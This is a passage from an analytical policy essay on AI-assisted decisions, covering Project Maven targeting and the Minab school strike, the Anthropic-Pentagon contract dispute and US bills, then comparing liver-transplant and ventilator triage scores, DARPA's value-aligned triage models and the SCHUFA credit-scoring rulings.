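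Speed could also give people more time to judge. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said analysts used to spend about 3% of their time on analysis and 97% gathering data. If software did all the gathering, the same staff would have about 33 times as many hours for analysis. They could handle ten times as many targets and still study each one for more than three times as long.

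But an anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting another five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. If the military used both gains to strike 50 times as many targets, each target would get a third less analysis than it did before Maven. So whether the software helps civilians depends on how commanders use the time it saves. In Iran, they seem to have used much of it for more strikes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but the gains CSIS documents are in speed and staff numbers, not in the quality of judgment.

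It is also unclear how much all those strikes achieved. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first strikes. That doesn't make the earlier strikes disproportionate, but it is a reason to expect less from further strikes.

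### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The mission reported that 157 people were killed, including 123 children. Other counts of the dead go as high as 175. American officials told the New York Times that the military's investigation had also found the United States responsible.

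The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had since become a school. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime".

A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), relied on people involved in the internal review and attributed a larger role to AI. Military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Maven recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The command's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the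 strike, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

If Bloomberg is right, Maven had a part in the strike, but it is unclear how large a part. The old label was in the records with or without Maven, so planners working without it might have chosen the same building. Reports also suggest that people had a chance to stop the strike. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but as of 23 October it had not published them. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

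The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, which is a different offence from a disproportionate attack. The strike was not a failure to weigh harm against advantage. If planners believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility, they had no reason to count children there. A program that judged proportionality would have made the same mistake given the same record, since it would have compared a valuable target with very few expected civilian deaths.

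A ban on machine recommendations might have helped a little, if staff trusted Maven's list more than they would have trusted the old record behind it. Showing the record's age might have helped more. American collateral damage analysts must give a warning about old images, and software could easily attach the same kind of warning to every label.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. People who want AI to supply only facts should have little objection to this. If software detects a playground where the database lists a barracks and flags the site for an analyst to recheck, it supplies the kind of fact that was missing in Minab.

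The law professor Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the real fault was a badly designed process for choosing targets, and that putting a human in the loop does not repair such a process. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The system made no recommendation, but the wrong label was enough to lead the crew to shoot the plane down, killing 290 people, even though they had data that contradicted it.

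### Strikes before the Iran war

A correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), describes a strike during the 2019 raid that killed Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, later said that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

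Maven correctly detected a vehicle. By this account, the commander wrongly concluded that the people in it were a threat, a mistake he could not have made if the software had not drawn attention to them. Each additional object that a system detects gives someone another decision to make, often in a hurry.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars had long tracked alleged American strikes there, so he could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

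| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. Maven was partly meant to find more targets faster, so even a perfectly accurate version could raise the death toll.

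These figures cannot show that Maven caused any of the deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let less senior officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Comparing the two periods cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the software, and a few bad strikes could account for much of the difference in deaths per strike.

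Shabibi concludes only that, despite its advocates' claims, there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This seems right, although the looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could run this test, and even it may be unable to. After a series of air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer publicly credited Maven with helping find the targets. The military later admitted the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Yet Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for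 everything’* (2026).

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Days before the war began, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which made Maven's language model, Claude. Claude had been available on classified networks since Anthropic and Palantir became partners in November 2024, and the Pentagon signed a larger contract with Anthropic in July 2025. CSIS reports that when the two sides renegotiated that contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. It also wanted to drop restrictions it had previously accepted on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

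Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in their Pentagon work. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing among other things that it violated due process and the First Amendment. CSIS described the early results as mixed.

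The Brennan Center gives a different account of how the dispute began. In its account, the military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic then asked for promises about surveillance and autonomous weapons. This would mean that Anthropic, rather than the military, was trying to change the deal.

The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove politicians but not the directors of a software company. Commanders also need to know that a vendor won't withdraw a tool in the middle of a campaign because it disapproves of the mission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and would never be again.

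Anthropic's main argument was about reliability. According to Crootof, the company told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to use with autonomous weapons. She finds this credible because contractors normally profit from exaggerating what their products can do. She considers the designation a punishment meant to deter other companies. Anthropic's motives could be mixed, since a company may also gain customers and staff by looking principled, but that would not make the model any more reliable.

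The two contested limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on spying on Americans, did not concern proportionality. An officer could ask Claude whether five deaths are too many for a radio relay, and then make the decision, without breaking either limit. The military reportedly kept using Claude against Iran during the dispute, and neither side seems to have objected to a model recommending targets for a person to approve.

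But Anthropic's argument about reliability is hard to limit to autonomous weapons. If a model is too unreliable to fire without a person, its advice on whether to fire is safe only when a person checks it, and an officer with three minutes for each target can't check much.

Companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave, but these may not apply to the versions that armies use. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude covered only its general-access models, and the military's version, Claude Gov, is a separate defence product, so the contract matters more. A clause that permits "any lawful use" would let an officer ask for advice on proportionality, which seems lawful under the ICRC's interpretation.

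SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for classified networks. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of these models would run in Maven. Drinkall's simulated wars suggest that the choice of model could affect civilians.

### Bills before Congress

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Nearly all require some form of human control, but Just Security found that none fully defines it. The bills deal mostly with weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, and with the final decision to use force. Their prohibitions largely don't cover systems that help draw up the target list.

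Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to the proportionality rule. It would require operators to assess whether a system's outputs comply with American and international law, and make a named commander accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements". Accountability by class could undo much of the benefit, because a commander who answers for a whole class of strikes may judge the class once and never look at the individual cases, as Israeli officers described in Gaza.

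Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor people in the United States, and to kill without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the last ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than trained people do. This test is sensible for software that identifies tanks, but it would not work for verdicts on proportionality because there are no agreed correct answers to check them against.

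Some of these ideas are now in the annual defence bill. The Senate's version would require that commanders can supervise and stop an AI system's use of force, and that the military trains staff to question and override its outputs. It would also set up a repository of failures. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the House's version would extend it to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The extension would cover target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

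The House wording does not distinguish between supporting a decision and recommending one, so the same directive would cover an AI system that draws a yellow box around a lorry and one that judges a strike proportionate. This seems reasonable after Minab, since acting on a wrong fact can kill as many people as acting on a wrong recommendation. The bill would also have the Pentagon sort AI systems into categories with different constraints, so the Pentagon could still restrict verdicts more strictly than detections. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but warned that the hard part will be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves.

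None of the bills addresses the pace of targeting. Just Security notes that Airwars called the 17,000 targets the United States and Israel struck in 40 days "near unprecedented in modern conflict". On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

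Congress could set a minimum review time. If a qualified person spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the reviews would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. That is a small number for a military with more than 100,000 Maven users. But it would spread the decisions among more people, and officers disagree widely about how much civilian harm is acceptable. The rule also couldn't make anyone think for the full half hour, but it would remove the excuse that there wasn't time.

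The two chambers still have to agree on a single text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January. In the meantime, members can ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians, as *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) urges. The most useful question may be which strikes used Maven, because without that answer nobody outside the Pentagon can find out whether it has reduced or increased civilian deaths.

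## Scores that rank patients for ventilators, livers and battlefield care

Doctors sometimes have to choose which of several patients gets a treatment that could save any of them, and some health systems rank the patients with a score. The score predicts an outcome, such as survival, rather than judging whose life matters most, and a rule turns the prediction into a place in the queue. Supporters of facts-only systems want a similar arrangement in war, where a machine would forecast and people would set the rule. But the choice of what to predict may already determine which patients come first.

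### Ventilators in the pandemic

In early 2020, American hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them short of ventilators. States and hospital groups wrote or revised rationing plans, known as crisis standards of care. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, all the plans dropped "first come, first served" and gave priority to the patients most likely to survive. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* points out that treating people in order of arrival would have favoured people who could easily get to a hospital.

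The plans estimated the chance of survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, using measurements such as blood pressure, blood oxygen and the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. Totals range from 0, when all six systems work normally, to 24, the worst possible score. Planners divided this scale into bands. Under New York's guideline, a patient with more than 11 points would have gone into the lowest-priority group. Some plans added points for chronic illnesses.

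*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the records of the same critically ill patients. One guideline put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest group and the other put 8.9% there, and the two groups contained substantially different sets of patients.

Under New York's guideline, doctors were also to score each patient again after 48 hours and give the ventilator to someone else if the patient was not improving enough. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, 72.8% of patients lost their ventilators at that point. But the paper cites a study of 103 COVID-19 patients in which the change in SOFA over the first 48 hours did not predict who survived intensive care.

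Disability groups objected to some plans' outright exclusions. A 2010 Alabama plan said people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for a ventilator, and the state withdrew it in April 2020 after a complaint to federal civil rights officials. The SOFA score also put some disabled patients at a disadvantage, because its coma scale gives a worse result to someone with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak, even when that person is fully conscious. Later in 2020, Tennessee and Utah agreed with federal officials to adjust SOFA for such patients and to stop considering long-term life expectancy.

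Counting chronic illnesses also put some racial minorities at a disadvantage, because they have higher rates of those illnesses. Massachusetts revised that part of its plan within weeks of publishing it. The evidence on SOFA itself is mixed. Both guidelines in the comparison put a slightly higher percentage of non-White patients in the lowest group. The New York simulation found no sign that the guideline would worsen disparities by age, race or ethnicity, but most of the patients in its crisis group were White or non-Hispanic, so the researchers urged caution.

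Adjusting the coma scale for a patient who cannot speak makes the forecast more accurate. Planners also had to decide what to forecast, which was not a question of accuracy. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that the published plans aimed mainly to save as many lives as possible, and that planners widely rejected maximizing the years of life saved. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same chance of leaving hospital alive would therefore have had the same priority. The United Kingdom had already chosen to maximize years of life when allocating livers.

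### The liver score and its five-year window

Before 2018, British transplant centres received livers from their own regions and mostly gave them to the patients in greatest need. In 2013 the health service asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after joining it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared ranking patients by need (who would die soonest without a transplant), utility (who would do best with one) and benefit (whose survival a transplant would extend the most). In 2014 the working group recommended ranking by benefit, and the national scheme began in March 2018.

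NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules. When an adult donor is brain-dead, the most urgent patients get the first chance of the liver. If none of them takes it, a computer usually calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every suitable adult with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The score uses 16 characteristics of the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six of the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the surgeon decides whether to accept. One time in ten, the computer instead randomly selects a separate list of patients with unusual conditions and ranks them by waiting time.

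Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the score, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. Let S₀(t) be the probability that a patient is alive after t years without a transplant, and S₁(t) the probability with this particular liver. The score is

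∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt,

which is the area between the two survival curves over the first five years. Put more simply, it is the time the patient can expect to live in the next five years with the liver, minus the time the patient can expect to live in those years without it. Anything that happens after year five counts for nothing.

The patients below are invented, and all figures are in years.

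| Invented patient | Next 5 years, without / with transplant | Score | Whole life, without / with transplant | Lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 28, failing fast | 1.5 / 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 / 40 | 38.5 |
| Man of 66, failing fast | 1.5 / 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 / 14 | 12.5 |
| Woman of 30, declining slowly | 3.5 / 4.5 | 1.0 | 6 / 40 | 34 |

The first two patients have equal scores, although the woman would gain about three times as many years from the liver as the man. The official tie-break would give the first offer to the one with the lower registration number. The 30-year-old woman would gain 34 years but comes last, because she can expect to live through most of the five-year window without a transplant. If the score counted whole lifetimes, the man would come last. Both rankings use the same medical forecasts, so the order depends on how many future years the designers decided to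 count.

Among patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit, the median score was 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe on standard measures. The model predicted almost the same survival after a transplant for both groups (1,599 and 1,573 days). Nearly all of the gap in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 days for the younger.

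Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant. The half of the score that predicts survival after a transplant therefore hardly separates them. As a result, the score mostly measures need, even though its supporters had presented that prediction as the main reason to adopt it.

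The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. The score therefore gives no weight to survival beyond five years, though apparently nobody decided that those later years were worthless. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would understate what younger people gain.

A longer window would not simply put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared the survival of patients with and without transplants over a period much longer than five years. The survival gain was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 years for those aged 70 or over. These figures may be distorted because people who get a transplant can differ in other ways from those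 who don't. Even this longer period leaves out decades that a young recipient might live.

The first version of the score also made a factual error. It predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For about three years, the score rarely directed livers to cancer patients. The health service re-estimated the model in October 2022. Better data can in principle correct this kind of error. It could also make a ten-year forecast possible, but someone would still have to decide whether years six to ten should count.

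### The complaints and the 2025 review

In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had been about 40 days before the scheme. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had been on the list for two years. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, recount that she learned of the score by accident and found that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. Officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She finally saw how much her age counted from an online calculator that a surgeon and his team had built.

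The health service replied that there are not enough livers and that its first duty is to prevent deaths on the waiting list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. The health service has a good argument for treating the most urgent patients first, since giving a liver to someone who will die this month, before someone who can wait two years, may save both. But this only works if the second patient's turn comes, and new urgent cases keep joining the list. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a later transplant less likely to succeed.

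The official death figures support the health service less clearly than its reply suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted some of the later years. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies that found the scheme saved lives, but suspect the improvement came from sharing livers nationally or from better measurement of need.

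The health service then reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, asked for a clearer explanation of the score, a review of how it treats age, and some weight for quality of life. Some patients on the list had itching so severe they could hardly sleep, and others reported suicidal thoughts. A score that counts only survival values a year with these symptoms the same as a year of good health.

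According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft review that September, the main recommendations were to use a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and to avoid using age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a calculator that patients could use. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the benefit score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* shows that in November statisticians were still working out what effects the recommendations would have.

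So the review proposed ranking patients by a different quantity, as well as predicting it better. Its advice on age also involves a trade-off, because a forecast that ignores age will be less accurate if older patients really do die sooner without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues would rather adjust the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society thinks fair, though they admit that dropping age might be easier to defend to the public. Adjusting the ranking seems to me the better design only if the adjustment is visible, because patients could then dispute it without also disputing the forecast.

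### Software that copies a chosen medic

In 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment. Its researchers build triage software meant to decide as a particular trusted person would, rather than by one public rule. The programme is for emergencies, such as mass-casualty events, in which experienced medics disagree and there may be no right answer to train the software on.

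The researchers begin by describing the person. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu and colleagues drew on earlier research and interviews with triage experts to choose attributes that affect people's decisions and whether others trust them. They tested six:

- protocol focus, or how closely someone sticks to the standard procedure
- fairness
- risk aversion
- continuing care, or how far someone favours a patient already in treatment
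- moral desert, or how much it matters whether a patient deserves help
- utilitarianism

Researchers wrote 62 short triage scenarios and labelled the possible answers as high or low on an attribute. A medic's answers to such scenarios can serve as a profile.

The next step is to make the software fit the profile. Hu and colleagues did this by putting a description of the target, such as a medic who is highly averse to risk, into their language models' instructions, without retraining the models. They also ran the models with the opposite description and counted each resulting answer as a vote against that choice. A model scored well if it picked the answer whose label matched the target. The models they used, including Llama 2, are now very old.

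*ALIGN* (2025) presents software for comparing such decision-makers. In one scenario, a thief is more seriously injured than another patient. A model without a profile treated the thief first because of the injuries, while one set to high moral desert might favour the other patient. *DecisionFlow* (2025) applies a different method to the same kind of attributes, including a setting for low fairness.

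*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which In the Moment funded, tested whether these methods work outside triage. The researchers defined three people with low, medium and high tolerance for risk, and had software choose insurance plans for each. An older kind of AI that reasons from similar past cases matched these risk tolerances about as well as GPT-4 and GPT-5, and slightly better for the person with medium tolerance.

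High and low labels don't fit people in the middle. Suppose a medic favours the more deserving patient in 15 out of 20 cases. Software set to "high" would do so in all 20. It would agree with the medic 75% of the time, but would differ in all five cases where the medic set desert aside. The 2024 scenarios also mostly tested one attribute at a time, whereas a real casualty may involve four at once, and someone then has to weight them, as in Denver.

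DARPA planned to test trust by showing triage professionals the decisions of people, aligned software and ordinary software, without revealing which was which, and asking which decision-maker they would delegate to. Hiding the source is sensible because people may distrust a decision merely because a machine made it. The four papers above measure how well software matches a target, but not whether a medic would delegate a decision to it.

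A medic's willingness to delegate would also be weak evidence that the software's decisions were good, since a medic who undervalues older patients may gladly use software that does the same. Medics also aren't free to choose some of the values they apply. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, even if one is an enemy. Software that copied a medic's views about who deserves care could break that rule, so an army would have to set such limits first and let the profile operate only within them.

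### Public rules, bedside judgment and war

A doctor at the bedside can notice things that a formula leaves out. The British scheme still allows for this by letting transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Those livers accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls the centres' discretion a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages, and wants to keep it until a new system has proved fair.

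But bedside judgment can differ from one hospital to the next, and patients can rarely see the reasons behind it. The researchers who ran the New York simulation list advantages of a score, including consistency, accountability and less guilt for doctors who have to ration care. According to a BMJ blog post, allocation algorithms also force people to state their values and how much weight each should get. Patients could challenge the five-year window because it was written into a formula, whereas nobody could have found out if a surgeon had privately ignored everything after year five.

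But publishing a rule isn't enough. The health service had publicised the list of patient and donor characteristics, but the score's problem with age came largely from the outcome it predicted. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people pay too much attention to what goes into an algorithm and too little to what it predicts. A calculator helps because patients can change one fact and see the effect without understanding the mathematics.

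Doctors and patients help decide the main principles of the allocation rule, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*. Manas's bulletin reports that the advisory groups for each organ now need patient partners present for a quorum. Senior managers still take the final decision, according to the British Liver Trust. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* found apparent support for using AI among the members of the public surveyed, and suggests that this support could give the practice democratic legitimacy.

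Narayanan and colleagues want a wider debate. They think automation favours utilitarian rules because years of life are easy to add up, while no committee wants to decide how much to penalise a patient for drinking. They also acknowledge that participation can be slow. An American kidney scheme took a decade to develop, while a far worse system stayed in place.

Patients compete for livers, but they all benefit from a scheme that uses the organs well. Anyone might need a liver one day, at 28 or at 66, so people can judge the rule before they know whether it will favour them. Patients can also organise, and 103 people signed the patient groups' statement within a week in April 2025. By contrast, a family living beside an ammunition store has no say in the rule and gains nothing from the attack that endangers it. The officers who decide how many civilian deaths to accept do not expect to be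 among the civilians at risk.

This weakens the analogy between a liver score and a machine's verdict on proportionality. Public rules get some of their authority from the people who live under them, and a military rule can't get authority that way even if the army publishes every weight. An army could still publish what its casualty estimates predict and over what period, which is the part of the medical practice that exposed the five-year window. The American worksheet counted deaths from blast and fragments but not from the loss of electricity, so the period it covered ended within moments of the explosion. An enemy would gain little from knowing whether an estimate covers the following month, and outsiders could debate whether it should.

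## Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

In lending, a credit bureau often estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, and a bank then decides whether to lend. Supporters of facts-only systems want a very similar arrangement in war. But in December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA that producing the estimate can itself be the decision.

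### The bureau's probability and the lender's stakes

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA scores a person by assigning them to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has. If 15 out of 100 similar borrowers failed to repay, the next one has a default probability of about 15%.

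That number doesn't tell a bank whether to lend. Suppose the bank earns 10 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 90 on a default. If p is the probability of default, the average profit is

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 90 = 10 − 100p,

so lending pays as long as p is below 10%. This is the same kind of threshold as the one for labelling a house occupied, and it moves when the stakes change. The lenders below are invented, and all of them are considering the same applicant.

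| Lender | Profit if repaid | Loss on default | Lends if default is less likely than | Average profit on an applicant at 15% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, unsecured loan | 10 | 90 | 10% | −5 | Refused |
| Bank, loan secured on a car | 10 | 40 | 20% | +2.5 | Accepted |
| Lender charging high interest | 30 | 90 | 25% | +12 | Accepted |

The bureau can supply the 15% without knowing what a lender earns. Each lender supplies its own stakes and doesn't need to know how the bureau calculated the score. Jeffrey wanted scientists and decision-makers to divide their work in the same way.

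The division works better in lending than it would in war, partly because a lender's profit and loss are both sums of money. Lenders can also check the forecasts for the people they accept by seeing who repays, but they never find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid.

Even so, the 10% cut-off reflects only the bank's interests. Of every 100 applicants with a 15% risk of default, 85 would repay. The bank refuses all 100 because the 850 it would earn from those 85 doesn't cover the 1,350 it would lose on the other 15. Some of the 85 may have needed a car to get to work. If the bank had to count a loss of 10 for each good borrower it refused, the cut-off would rise to about 18% (20 ÷ 110) and the applicant at 15% would get the loan. The forecast would be the same, but the decision would change because somebody had chosen to count the applicant's interests too.

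### The case against SCHUFA

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but said the factors in the score and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

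In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act. She then sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central legal question to the CJEU in 2021.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a credit score is itself such a decision when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract.

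According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm to an applicant came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The Court disagreed, holding that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it significantly affected the applicant because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

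The Court judged whether the processing was automated by looking at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the bank responded to it. The processing would therefore still count as automated if a clerk at the bank signed every refusal, provided that the bank drew strongly on the score. The American assurance that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot would not satisfy this test.

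The Court also relied on a gap that SCHUFA's reading would have left in the law. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ this information. The bank might have to, but it couldn't, because a bank generally doesn't know how the bureau arrived at the score.

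An investigator looking into an air strike could face the same gap. The commander might have approved the strike because the software forecast two deaths, without knowing how that number was calculated. The company that built the software would know, or could find out, but might reply that it only supplied an estimate.

Under the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided one. They had already expressed serious doubts that it did, because the relevant German provision regulated the use of a score but not its calculation.

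The Court's argument differs from that of Rudner and Douglas, who held that scientists' values affect the facts they report. The Court relied on how banks used SCHUFA's score, and did not find that the score contained a value judgment. It could have reached the same result even if it had accepted that the score was a pure forecast. Similarly, a developer who removed every value choice from a casualty estimate would have met Rudner and Douglas's objection, but the estimate could still determine who is bombed.

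### Explanations, and attempts to change the law

On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied it to AI in general, pointing out that AI systems, like credit bureaus, often do preparatory work for other people's decisions (DataGuidance's *Hamburg* summarises the opinion). The CJEU had not yet said what kind of explanation people could expect.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 in a case against the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that the explanation a person receives must let them understand and challenge the automated decision. The bureau must explain the procedure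 and principles it actually applied, but it doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must still give that information to the authority or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to know (CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*).

This is a sensible standard for military software too. A commander could use a note explaining that the forecast of two deaths assumes an empty school and would rise to nine if the school were open, but has little use for a million lines of code. Armies could also adopt the Court's solution for secrets by letting a cleared investigator see information withheld from the public.

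A 2024 government bill in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, proposed replacing the doubtful provision with a new section 37a of the data protection act. According to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament, the Bundestag adopted a largely similar section on 17 April 2026, together with a law on consumer credit. SCHUFA had introduced a thoroughly reformed score a month earlier.

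Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, had argued in February that the draft would not create the promised legal certainty, and had criticised in particular its absolute ban on using address data. The old provision had allowed bureaus to use addresses if they also used other data and told the person. An address may well help predict who repays, so a ban can make the forecast less accurate. The reason for accepting this is that people shouldn't get a worse score because of their neighbours' debts. That is a judgment about fairness, and the draft applied it to the bureau's half of the work, which is supposed to be purely factual.

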